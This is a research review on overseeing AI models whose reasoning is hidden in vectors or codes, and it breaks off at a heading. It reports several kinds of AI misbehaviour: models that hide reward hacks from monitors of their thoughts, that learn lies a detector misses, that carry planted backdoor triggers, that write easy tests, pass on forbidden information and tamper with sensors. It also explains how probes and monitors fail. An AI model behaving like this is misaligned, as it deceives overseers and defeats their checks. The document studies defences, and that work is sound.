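| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The case with only the arming trigger matters most for supervision, because the model's actions look almost normal even though its training paired that trigger with immoral reasoning. Ramjee defines a hidden state as armed if adding the release trigger would make the model act immorally. This lets him label states without interpreting the vectors.

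He then trained a separate logistic probe on each of six vectors. The probes learned to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, where the actions differ. He tested whether they could also distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, where the actions are nearly the same. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both comparisons and a detection score of 0.5.

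| Vector | Accuracy, actions differ | Accuracy, actions alike | Detection score, actions alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 0.951 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% | 0.922 |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% | 0.651 |

The first vector carried the strongest signal. Averaging all six vectors before probing lowered the accuracy on the harder comparison to 68.7%. Ramjee argues that the model plans immorally at first and then suppresses the plan as it settles on a moral action, so he recommends monitoring the earliest vectors. Critics that predict correct answers showed the opposite pattern.

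The probes also detected a difference that a general comparison of vectors barely shows. At the first position, vectors from armed and ordinary prompts had an average similarity of 0.995, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, but a probe could still tell most of them apart.

### Did the probes detect the reasoning or the trigger?

A simpler explanation for these scores is that the probes may have learned to recognise a trace of the arming trigger, whatever reasoning went with it. Only one side of each comparison has that trigger in its prompts. The model computes the first vector directly from the prompt, so we would expect the trace to be strongest there and to fade later, as the scores do. Ramjee designed the comparisons so that the probes couldn't succeed by detecting the release trigger, but they could still have relied on the arming trigger.

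A better test would use several arming triggers. If a probe trained with some of them still worked with one left out of training, a trace of a particular marker couldn't explain the result. Another control would pair an equally unusual marker with moral reasoning and check that the probe doesn't fire.

It is also uncertain how much immoral reasoning the vectors contain. In the last stage of training, vectors replace all five steps. Examples with the arming trigger and ordinary examples then have the same kind of target, a moral action, so nothing in that stage requires different reasoning for the two. About 30% of the examples still came from earlier stages with some written steps, which may have preserved the difference in reasoning.

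The vectors seem to have some influence on what the model does. With both triggers, it acted morally 43.7% of the time after two vectors and 12.4% after six. But nobody removed or swapped the vectors to test this directly. Ramjee notes that planted behaviour may differ from misalignment that arises naturally, and that he tested only one small Coconut-type model.

### Where labels come from when nobody can read the state

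Researchers often label a state by controlling the input. Cundy and Gleave put the relevant facts in the prompt, so they knew which answer was a lie. This method produces many labels easily, but a probe can then succeed by detecting the input instead of the state, as may have happened with Ramjee's trigger.

Controlling the input is harder with continuous thoughts. Cundy and Gleave could give their model a dishonest answer written by another model and record their model's activations. Researchers can't write a dishonest continuous thought because they don't know which vector would represent one. They have to find a prompt that makes the model produce one, and then they need independent evidence that the thought is dishonest.

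Later behaviour can supply that evidence. If the model goes on to lie, the researcher can label the earlier hidden states as preceding a lie. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues labelled activations in a similar way for factual errors. They had Gemma-3-12B write long answers, then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check each claim by searching the web. A probe trained on these labels detected false claims with a score of 0.94.

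Labels based on a model's behaviour miss reasoning that doesn't show in that behaviour. A model that considers lying but then answers honestly would be labelled honest, although a supervisor might want to know that it considered lying. If the labels record only whether the model got the right answer, the probe is just another step critic.

Planted tasks such as Ramjee's cover some of these unseen cases, because the researcher decides during training which prompts go with bad reasoning. The labels can still be wrong for individual examples. Ramjee labelled the probes' training data by the triggers in the prompt, but about one in eight prompts with both triggers still led to a moral action, so by his own definition some of those states weren't armed. A model may also represent a habit researchers trained into it quite differently from one it picked up by itself.

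It makes sense to train a probe on labels from one source and test it on labels from another. For example, a probe trained on a planted task would be more convincing if it also predicted bad behaviour in unaltered models.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms if the property is rare. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 is bad, and the probe detects 90% of bad trajectories but also flags 1% of good ones. Among 100,000 trajectories, 100 are bad and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The share of alarms that are real is

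$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 8\%$$

The same probe is much more useful when bad trajectories are common:

| Bad trajectories | Real alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Accuracy on an even mix of good and bad cases can therefore be misleading. Ramjee's best probe was right 89.4% of the time on such a mix. If it were equally accurate on armed and unarmed trajectories, and one trajectory in 1,000 were armed, fewer than one in 100 of the trajectories it flagged would be armed.

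Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the probe's alarms real, but the probe then misses more lies. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, about 8% of alarms from Cundy and Gleave's detector would be real at the lower of its two thresholds, and it would miss a tenth of the lies. At the higher threshold, about 40% of alarms would be real, but the detector would miss about a third of the lies.

A second check on the flagged cases often works better. If another test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will also flag 81 of the 90 real alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms will be real. Two probes on the same activations are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes. For hidden reasoning, the second check might be to run the model again on a changed prompt and see how its behavior changes.

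Prasad and colleagues had an easier task, since models make false claims quite often. On the trained model's answers, 85% of their monitor's flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the false claims.

### Measuring with a probe and rewarding with it

A supervisor who uses a probe only for measurement can have people investigate what it flags without changing the model's training. Including the probe's score in the reward is much riskier, because training can then change the activations the probe measures without changing the model's behaviour.

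For example, with the flawed grader, a penalty of 0.39 was enough to make honesty the better strategy at 90% detection. If detection fell to 10% during training, the penalty would have to exceed 3.9, but a supervisor who looked only at the number of alarms would think the problem had nearly disappeared.

In training, random false alarms mostly add noise to the updates, because an exploiting attempt is still 90 times as likely to be penalized as an honest one. But if the probe always flags a certain kind of harmless reasoning, such as thinking about how someone else might cheat, training will discourage that reasoning.

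Google saw a similar problem with readable reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that trained on the model's written thoughts. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over training. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.

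Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The hacks that the model mentioned in its thoughts would fall from about 89 to 80, and the unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would conclude that the model was improving.

In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate. Google treats this as evidence that the pressure on the thoughts caused the decline. The evidence comes from a single small run, and written thoughts differ from activations because training acts directly on the words a model produces. But the result shows that a monitor can lose much of its value during training while the behaviour it monitors gets worse.

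### When training with a lie detector produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave tested how much a lie detector's accuracy matters when the detector influences training. They simulated reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless the detector flags the lie. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The detector affected only the labels on a fixed set of answers, and a reward model then learned from these labels.

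GRPO produced a model that lied 8% of the time when the detector used in training caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time when it caught 57%. Deception rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once detection fell below about 75%.

The result with the weaker detector is surprising at first. If the model had told the same mix of lies as the dataset, lying would have earned

$$0.43\times 2+0.57\times(-1)=0.29$$

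on average, compared with 1 for the truth. But the 57% described lies written before training, and the trained model's lies were mostly ones that the detector missed. So a detection rate measured before training can be a very poor guide to the incentives during training.

Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO, which trains on existing pairs of answers instead of having the model generate new ones. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the trained model lied 15% of the time, and the rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. They think the rate stayed low because DPO gives the model less opportunity to explore.

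A penalty for drifting from a trusted reference model also made a big difference. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, GRPO produced mostly deceptive models under a weak penalty, but deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

These results come from one dataset and fairly small models, so the exact thresholds probably won't hold for other datasets or larger models. The judge that counted the lies agreed with people 91% of the time, so its errors might explain the difference between 8% and 15%, but not the difference between 8% and 93%.

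### Rewards from probes

The best evidence that a probe can serve directly as a reward comes from Prasad and colleagues. Whenever one of their probes flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning used these scores as the main part of the reward. The base model also graded whether each response was legible and on topic, so a high probe score alone wasn't enough.

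The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Ten of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made it more careful afterwards, and 13 came from resolving the flagged claims. With the same monitor and corrections, the untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31%, so the probes were useful even without training.

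The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it did not achieve this by providing less information. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any systematic mistakes it made could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

As an important safeguard, the reward probes scored the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Training could therefore raise the score only by changing the text. After training, the probes worked just as well for choosing among answers when they used the trained model's own activations. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case it was easier for the model to learn the desired behaviour than to evade the probe, but they accept that more training might change this.

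It is hard to see how this safeguard would work for continuous thoughts, because there is no text for the frozen copy to process. A supervisor could feed the copy the trained model's vectors instead, but training may have changed what those vectors represent, and the copy would then misinterpret them.

### Should developers use probes in training?

One argument for using probes in training is that some tasks have no cheap and reliable measure of success. A probe can add a standard that the final result doesn't measure, and it costs little to run. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search. They also argue that a probe is harder to exploit than a large reward model because it is simple and relies on features the model has already learned.

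Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, argues more broadly for using information about a model's internals to guide training while it is under way. Developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and try again.

Critics worry about losing the ability to inspect the model. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises the objection that optimising against any interpretability method eventually degrades it, because the pressure moves into parts of the model that researchers don't understand. A probe used to train a model is also no longer an independent test of it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research into this kind of training, without endorsing its use in frontier models. It argues that the approach could plausibly help with safety, and that only research can show whether it does.

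Cundy and Gleave recommend four safeguards for anyone who trains with a lie detector:

- The detector should catch more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data.
- The training method should limit exploration by learning from existing answers.
- A strong penalty should keep the model close to a trusted, honest reference model.
- Separate monitors that played no part in training should check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

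The first and last are especially hard to apply to continuous thoughts. To show that a probe catches 90% of dishonest reasoning, a supervisor needs a representative set of dishonest hidden states with reliable labels. So far, the only labelled set comes from a model that Ramjee built to have such states. A separate monitor trained on the same set could rely on the same trigger, and would then fail in the same cases as the probe it was meant to check.

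## How can a compressed plan be checked before it is carried out?

A supervisor can decode a compressed plan into words or pictures, simulate it, or let the system carry out a short part before another review. These checks catch some plans that won't work. They are much weaker at showing that a plan uses acceptable means, because training mostly makes the compressed plan keep information that predicts success or helps reconstruct the original text or state, and lets it drop the rest.

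### What MuZero's states have to preserve

MuZero is a DeepMind system that learns to plan in games without knowing the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

$$s^0=h(o),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

MuZero's function $h$ turns the observed board or screen $o$ into a hidden state. Given a possible move $a^k$, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. From each hidden state, $f$ predicts a policy (how likely MuZero is to choose each move) and a value. MuZero uses these predictions to search through many sequences of moves, makes one move, and searches again from the new position.

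MuZero is trained to predict only reward, value and policy, up to five moves ahead, so its hidden states don't have to match the real position or contain enough information to reconstruct it. A person can read the chess moves that MuZero considers, but not its predictions of the resulting positions. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi.

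Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain what such a model may leave out. Take a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number. The one-step update is

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

where $a$ is the action the policy chooses, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them.

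Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by a path or across a flower bed, both routes take equally long, and the reward depends only on arrival. If the value is 0.9 in both places, the update is the same whichever place the model predicts, so the model doesn't need to distinguish them. If we add a second function that is 0 on the path and −1 in the flower bed, the updates differ, and a value-equivalent model has to distinguish the two places.

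Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Two sufficiently different policies and three independent functions leave up to 140 of them undetermined. With two such policies and ten independent functions, the true environment is the only equivalent model.

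MuZero doesn't fully achieve even value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Its errors in predicting reward grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences the agent rarely took. The model is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar plans, the ones a supervisor might most want to check.

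### Codes that replace written reasoning

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opening part of written solutions with codes from a fixed table. An encoder turns each run of 16 tokens into a vector and picks the nearest entry in the table. The table has 64 entries for logic puzzles, 512 for a maze and 1,024 for mathematics. A decoder has to rebuild the 16 tokens from the code and the question. A language model then trains on solutions that begin with a varying number of codes and continue in ordinary text.

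This training makes a code preserve wording that the decoder can't guess from the question. It gives no extra weight to words that matter for safety, so it penalizes a missing "not" no more than any other missing word that is equally hard to guess.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 37.9% on seven sets of mathematics problems when it reasoned with codes and 33.4% when it wrote out its reasoning in full. The responses with codes were about a tenth shorter. In the maze, where an agent has to collect keys to open doors, a smaller model found a workable route within ten attempts in 62.8% of cases with codes, compared with 43% with written reasoning.

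### Subgoals for robots

A robot's plan can be a series of subgoals, each a vector that represents a future camera image. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, which plans at two levels. The high-level model predicts the effect of a macro-action, a short vector (four numbers for a real robot arm) that summarises a stretch of movement. The planner searches for macro-actions whose predicted result is close to the goal image, and the first predicted state becomes the subgoal. A low-level planner then searches for individual movements that reach that subgoal.

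HWM picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 70% of trials, while the same kind of planner without subgoals never succeeded. That planner succeeded in 80% of trials when people prepared subgoals for it, so its main difficulty was finding suitable intermediate targets.

Training scores a macro-action only by how well it predicts the later state, so the macro-action can leave out details of the path that don't affect where the arm and the cup end up. The low-level planner chooses the path later.

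More recent work mostly tries to make subgoals more reliable or to find them with less computation. Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, replaced HWM's high-level search with a small network trained to guide the choice of subgoals. This raised success rates by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated tasks and matched HWM on the fourth. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) instead restricts the search to a standard bell-curve distribution to produce reliable subgoals, but planning is slower than with simpler models.

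### How much a short code leaves open

Eight codes from a table of 512 carry

$$8\times\log_2 512=72\ \text{bits}$$

That is enough to distinguish about $4.7\times10^{21}$ plans, but each plan can still cover many executions. In Token Assorted, eight codes stand for 128 tokens. If each token had four equally plausible options, or 2 bits, the full text would contain 256 bits, and something other than the codes would have to determine the remaining 184. On average, each sequence of codes would fit $2^{184}$, or about $2.5\times10^{55}$, different texts.

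Most of those differences would be harmless choices of wording. But the component that carries out the plan makes all the choices, including any that matter. If a code means "go to the door", the robot's low-level controller decides whether to take the path or walk through the flower bed. Someone who approves the code approves every behaviour the controller might produce from it. If developers later retrain the controller, the same approved code may produce different behaviour.

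### Decoding the plan

Su and colleagues suggest that their decoder eases safety concerns about unreadable reasoning by turning the codes back into text. But the decoder also reads the question, so it can supply plausible details that the codes don't contain. The language model also learns its own use for each code, separately from the decoder. The main experiments measure accuracy, length and attention, so they don't establish that the model acts as the decoded text describes.

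*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) added a decoder to MuZero during training to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state. In Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the redrawn boards were accurate for familiar positions and stayed good for a few predicted moves. The decoder did worse on Atari games. It left out the ball in Breakout even when redrawing the current screen, and it blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Predictions were much worse beyond five steps ahead, the limit used in training.

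A ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out probably adds little to the decoder's error, even though the whole game depends on the ball. The hidden state may still contain the ball's position in a form the decoder can't recover, so an object missing from the picture could still affect the plan.

Training MuZero to be decodable doesn't seem to hurt its performance much. Guei and colleagues found similar playing strength with and without the decoder. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had earlier reported that training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate without changing its behaviour much.

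HWM's subgoals can be easier to inspect because a decoded subgoal is a picture of an intended scene. A supervisor could notice that the gripper is about to pick up the wrong object. But the picture doesn't show the route to that scene. The HWM paper also uses the pictures only as illustrations, so it doesn't report how many bad plans a person would catch.

### When a search exploits the score

Plans that look best to a model can be bad ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added subgoals to a small world model on a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They compared the predicted subgoals with states from a recorded trajectory:

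| Source of the macro-actions | Error at the first subgoal | Error at the second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectory | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search judged plans only by their predicted end. It found macro-actions whose predicted end was excellent but whose first subgoal was a poor target for the controller. With goals 50 steps away, the system succeeded in 38.7% of cases, compared with 52.7% without subgoals and 73.3% with true intermediate states. A supervisor who checked only the predicted end would have approved the bad plans.

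Decoding the chosen subgoals into pictures gave some warning, because the pictures were diffuse and didn't match arrangements the agent could reach. When Caselli and colleagues kept the search close to macro-actions from real trajectories, the pictures became sharper and the success rate rose to 48.7%.

According to *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to verify robot behaviour, a score used to rank plans from an independent source mainly needs to be accurate on average. But if a search tries to maximise the score, there must be no region where the score is badly wrong, because the search may find it.

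### A critic for imagined outcomes

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) is the most direct test of checking plans in a latent space. GPT-4o proposes three plans in words for a robot arm that moves coloured blocks. A world model predicts the result of each step as image features. A critic then scores whether the final state meets the goal and whether successive states fit together. Only the predicted states are unreadable, so this is an easier case than a plan that is itself an unreadable code.

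Each method attempted six tasks ten times:

| Method | Tasks completed | Executed plans that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 53.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o with predicted pictures | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| Critic with an older latent world model | 61.7% | 95.0% |
| Verify2Act | 83.3% | 100% |

The gap in completed tasks overstates the benefit of verification. On its own, GPT-4o chose a wrong plan in about 4 of its 28 failures, and the others came from slips in grasping or placing blocks. Verify2Act had far fewer slips, although all the methods used the same movement skills. Its plans may have been easier to carry out, but with 60 attempts per method, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

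A separate ranking test avoids this problem. On cleaned-up renderings of 42 real scenes, Verify2Act ranked a correct plan first 97.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the older world model and about 6% for guessing. With the raw camera images, Verify2Act fell to 71.4% and the older model to 23.8%.

The critic's approval was of little use when the world model was poor. With the older model, approved plans succeeded 59% of the time and unapproved ones 67%. The system still carried out unapproved plans once it ran out of attempts to replan. For approval to act as a safeguard, the robot would have to stop instead.

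### What 100 clean simulations establish

Simulating the whole system many times covers some of the choices that the code leaves open. Suppose the delivery robot completes 100 independent simulated trips under one plan and never enters the flower bed. If the true chance of entering it is $p$, the probability of 100 clean trips is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

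$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

So the robot could still enter the flower bed on up to about 3% of trips. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the supervisor would need about 3,000 clean trips.

This limit holds only if the simulator is sound and its trips resemble the real ones. If the simulator shows only half of all breaches, the limit rises to about 6%. If it has no flower beds, even a million clean trips provide no evidence about breaches involving them.

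The learned model that produced the plan is a poor simulator for checking it because it shares the planner's errors. MuZero's 800 "simulations" per move in board games are steps in its own search, not independent tests. When He and colleagues searched MuZero's model without guidance from its learned policy, the search failed completely in two of three environments. Wan and colleagues warn that a generated video may show a robot succeeding at a task the real robot would fail.

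Choosing a plan because it passed the test also weakens the evidence. Among 1,000 plans that each cause a breach 5% of the time, about six would pass all 100 simulations by luck. The supervisor should therefore test the chosen plan again with new simulations.

### Stopping when a prediction fails

During execution, a monitor can compare the predicted latent state with the one it computes from the camera and stop the robot if they differ too much. Wan and colleagues describe several similar detectors, including some that measure the world model's uncertainty.

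The threshold needs care because false alarms add up over a plan's many steps. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of sound plans with 50 steps. It is better to record the largest mismatch in each of many successful runs and set the threshold from those values. This can limit false alarms on similar runs, but may not do so on new tasks.

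A mismatch shows that the model was wrong, not that the robot did something unacceptable. If the model predicts that the robot will cross the flower bed and the robot does, there is no mismatch, so the monitor does not stop it.

### Reviewing after a short part

MuZero replans after every move, and HWM replans as new images arrive. A supervisor could review the plan at the same points. Each approval would then cover less, for example 16 tokens of reasoning instead of 128, and the supervisor would know what had happened so far.

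Caselli and colleagues tested whether replanning itself helps by comparing it with making one plan at the start and following its subgoals in order, though the low-level planner still adjusted its movements. With goals 50 steps away, following the original plan succeeded 64.0% of the time and replanning 48.7%. With goals 75 steps away, replanning did better, at 32.7% compared with 22.0%. Replanning can correct an early mistake, but it can also disrupt a good plan. A reviewer can avoid some disruption by checking the existing plan at each stage and asking for a new one only when something is wrong.

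Short stages help less when an action can't be undone. The supervisor has to check such an action before it starts, and by then earlier stages may have left no good alternative.

### Why a high value is not approval

As with the flawed grader, a good planner will cross the flower bed if that raises the expected reward, and better value estimates only make it do so more consistently.

If the two routes have the same value, a value-equivalent model may not represent the difference between them, in which case no decoder or probe could recover it from the predicted state. The supervisor would have to train the model to predict damage to the flower bed as well, which requires someone to anticipate that kind of damage.

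There is little evidence on this point. The robot experiments above measure whether plans reach their goals, not how often a reviewer rejects an effective plan because of its means. The closest approach in the survey by Wan and colleagues is a safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues built on a learned world model. A classifier identifies which observations count as failures, and the filter computes which predicted states make failure unavoidable. It can then replace a dangerous action before the robot takes it. The filter applies a standard other than success, but it covers only failures that the classifier can detect and the world model can predict.

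## What can people still require when they cannot read the steps?

People who can't read a model's hidden steps can still limit how long it works before it has to write something down, choose what earns a reward at that point, and train the model to write informatively. Developers make these choices during design and training, so nobody has to decode the hidden steps afterwards. This became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can do much more without writing than its predecessor and is harder to monitor through what it writes.

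### Measuring how far a model can go unread

Limiting how much computation a model does out of view requires a way to measure it. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth, which measures how much step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through readable text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since made the definition more exact. Its version treats the model as a network of small operations, each of which turns two 32-bit numbers into one. The depth is the largest number of operations counted along any path from input to output, with the count restarting whenever the path goes through readable text. If different networks would compute the same function, the shallowest one determines the depth.

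For an ordinary language model with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and room for $n$ tokens of text, Redwood gives the approximation

$$D\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding many numbers in pairs takes only a few rounds. Suppose a model has 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens. Each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the depth is 5,160. Looping multiplies this by the number of passes, and continuous thoughts multiply it by the number of vectors:

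| Model with the same 60 layers | Passes without readable text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5,160 |
| Looped four times | 4 | 20,640 |
| Six continuous thoughts | 6 | 30,960 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 | 5,160,000 |

The ordinary model's depth stays at 5,160 even if it writes 10,000 words of reasoning, because each step can affect the next only through a readable word. Redwood found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000.

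The research models in this field are not very deep by this measure. Coconut on GPT-2 has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a context window of 1,024 tokens. This gives it a depth of 804 per pass and 4,824 for six vectors, which is less than the ordinary 60-layer model. Huginn reaches about 10,700 over 32 passes. The concern is that a developer could scale continuous thoughts up to hundreds or thousands of steps in a large model.

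Redwood's test for readable text depends on where the text comes from, not on whether a person can follow it. The model must have learned to produce its tokens by imitating material that people understand. Developers must not add tokens that have no human meaning or retrain existing ones to carry another kind of data. The codes that replaced written reasoning in Token Assorted would fail this test. So would text from a natural language autoencoder placed between two hidden states, because training shapes that text to rebuild activations. But a chain of thought still counts as readable if ordinary reinforcement learning turns it into a garbled mixture.

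Redwood accepts this last result so that anyone who knows a model's design can calculate its depth before training. A low depth limits what the model can do between words, but doesn't guarantee that the words make sense.

### Readable checkpoints

A developer could combine hidden reasoning with regular review by having the model write a short note on its progress after every ten vectors and continue from the note. In the 60-layer example, this would cut the depth of 1,000 vectors from 5,160,000 to 51,600.

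The depth falls only if the next stretch starts from the note alone, so the developer would have to delete what the model stored during the hidden stretch and let it reread its note. If the model can still look up its old vectors, the hidden chain bypasses the note and the depth returns to 5,160,000. Redwood makes the same point about models that write text alongside a hidden state, and the swap experiments on CODI showed how much an answer can depend on the keys and values stored at earlier positions.

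This makes the note matter, but it also adds computation, because the model has to work out again anything it leaves out of the note. A 50-token note from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 830 bits, while a vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about 131,000.

Training can also undermine a checkpoint. If developers let gradients flow back through the note, as they do through Coconut's vectors, training could gradually turn the note into whatever signal most helps the next stretch, even if its words lose their meaning. Redwood therefore doesn't count text as readable if gradients pass through it. Choosing actual words, as ordinary language models do, normally blocks the gradient.

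A checkpoint lets a person stop the work partway, much like staged review of a robot's plan. A false note would usually hurt the model's performance, since the model has no other record of its earlier work, unless the task is short enough to redo. In the problem about Ana's pens, a model could write any note and then work out 15 from the question again. So a checkpoint is informative only when the task is too long to finish in one stretch of hidden reasoning, and these stretches have to get shorter as models get better at working without text.

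### Approval before the outcome is known

Even with readable notes, a model may learn that a certain kind of note pays off several steps later, for reasons its supervisors would reject. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval $A$, which the overseer gives on the action's foreseeable merits:

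$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+A(s_t,a_t)$$

The overseer considers what an action is likely to lead to when judging whether it is a sensible next step, but training gives the action no extra reward if it turns out well later.

With the flawed grader from earlier, an honest first step led to success 60% of the time and an exploiting one 95% of the time. Suppose the first step now ends in a written plan. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the exploit to mark down the exploiting plan, because it contains a detour that the overseer sees no reason for. That plan gets an approval of 0.4, and the honest plan gets 0.7. Ordinary training then rewards the exploit more by 0.35, while MONA rewards the honest plan more by 0.30.

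MONA gives much less protection when the whole exploit fits into one action, because the grader's score is then part of the immediate reward. With the same approvals, the honest action would earn 1.30 (a grader score of 0.60 plus approval of 0.70), and the exploit would earn 1.35 (0.95 plus 0.40). MONA also fails if the exploiting plan looks better to the overseer than the honest one.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it, and ordinary training taught it to pass on information in the summary that it wasn't supposed to use. In the third, a simple grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned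 to gain reward by tampering with a sensor. MONA avoided the undesired strategy in all three settings.

These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but two of the settings had only two steps, and the researchers knew in advance which strategy they wanted to prevent. MONA also has a drawback that grows as models become more capable. If a brilliant move looks pointless to the overseer, the model gets no credit for it, even when it works.

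When reasoning is hidden, an overseer can still judge actions without reading the computation behind each one. Developers could use Monte Carlo labels or a step critic inside a hidden stretch, as long as both credit and gradients stop at the next checkpoint. If gradients passed through, a later reward could still change the earlier vectors, and training at that step would no longer respond only to the overseer's approval.

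### Making the written reasoning informative

An overseer can't do much with a note that gives nothing away. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for a question $X$, written reasoning $C$ and output $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y\mid X)=\mathbb E\!\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid X,C)}{p(Y\mid X)}\right]$$

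If an output has a probability of 5% given the question alone and 80% given the question and the reasoning, the reasoning contributes $\log_2 16=4$ bits. If the reasoning leaves the probability unchanged, it contributes 0 bits.

The reward needs no labels or monitor, so it avoids the kind of pressure that seems to have made the model in Google's small run mention fewer of its reward hacks.

Bakker and Anwar started with three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made hard to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had learned from synthetic documents. The training improved monitorability in all three. In models that had not been altered in these ways, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses, and made the written reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

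Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty that the question leaves about the output. If a model gives the same answer 99% of the time whatever reasoning it writes, that reasoning can contribute at most about 0.08 bits of information about the answer. The method therefore has the least to reward on tasks that a model can do without reasoning in text, and these are a growing share of tasks. Longer outputs, such as programs, leave more uncertainty for the reasoning to reduce.

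The measure also doesn't capture whether people can read the steps, since a private code could carry as many bits as plain English. The improvement in monitoring suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in these tests. But for the same reason, rewarding informativeness wouldn't make a continuous thought readable.

Reasoning can be informative without being acceptable. A model that writes that it will exploit the grader, and then does so, would score well on informativeness. A supervisor would much rather have that than a model that exploits the grader without saying so, but someone still has to object to the exploit.

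### What OpenAI changed in Astra

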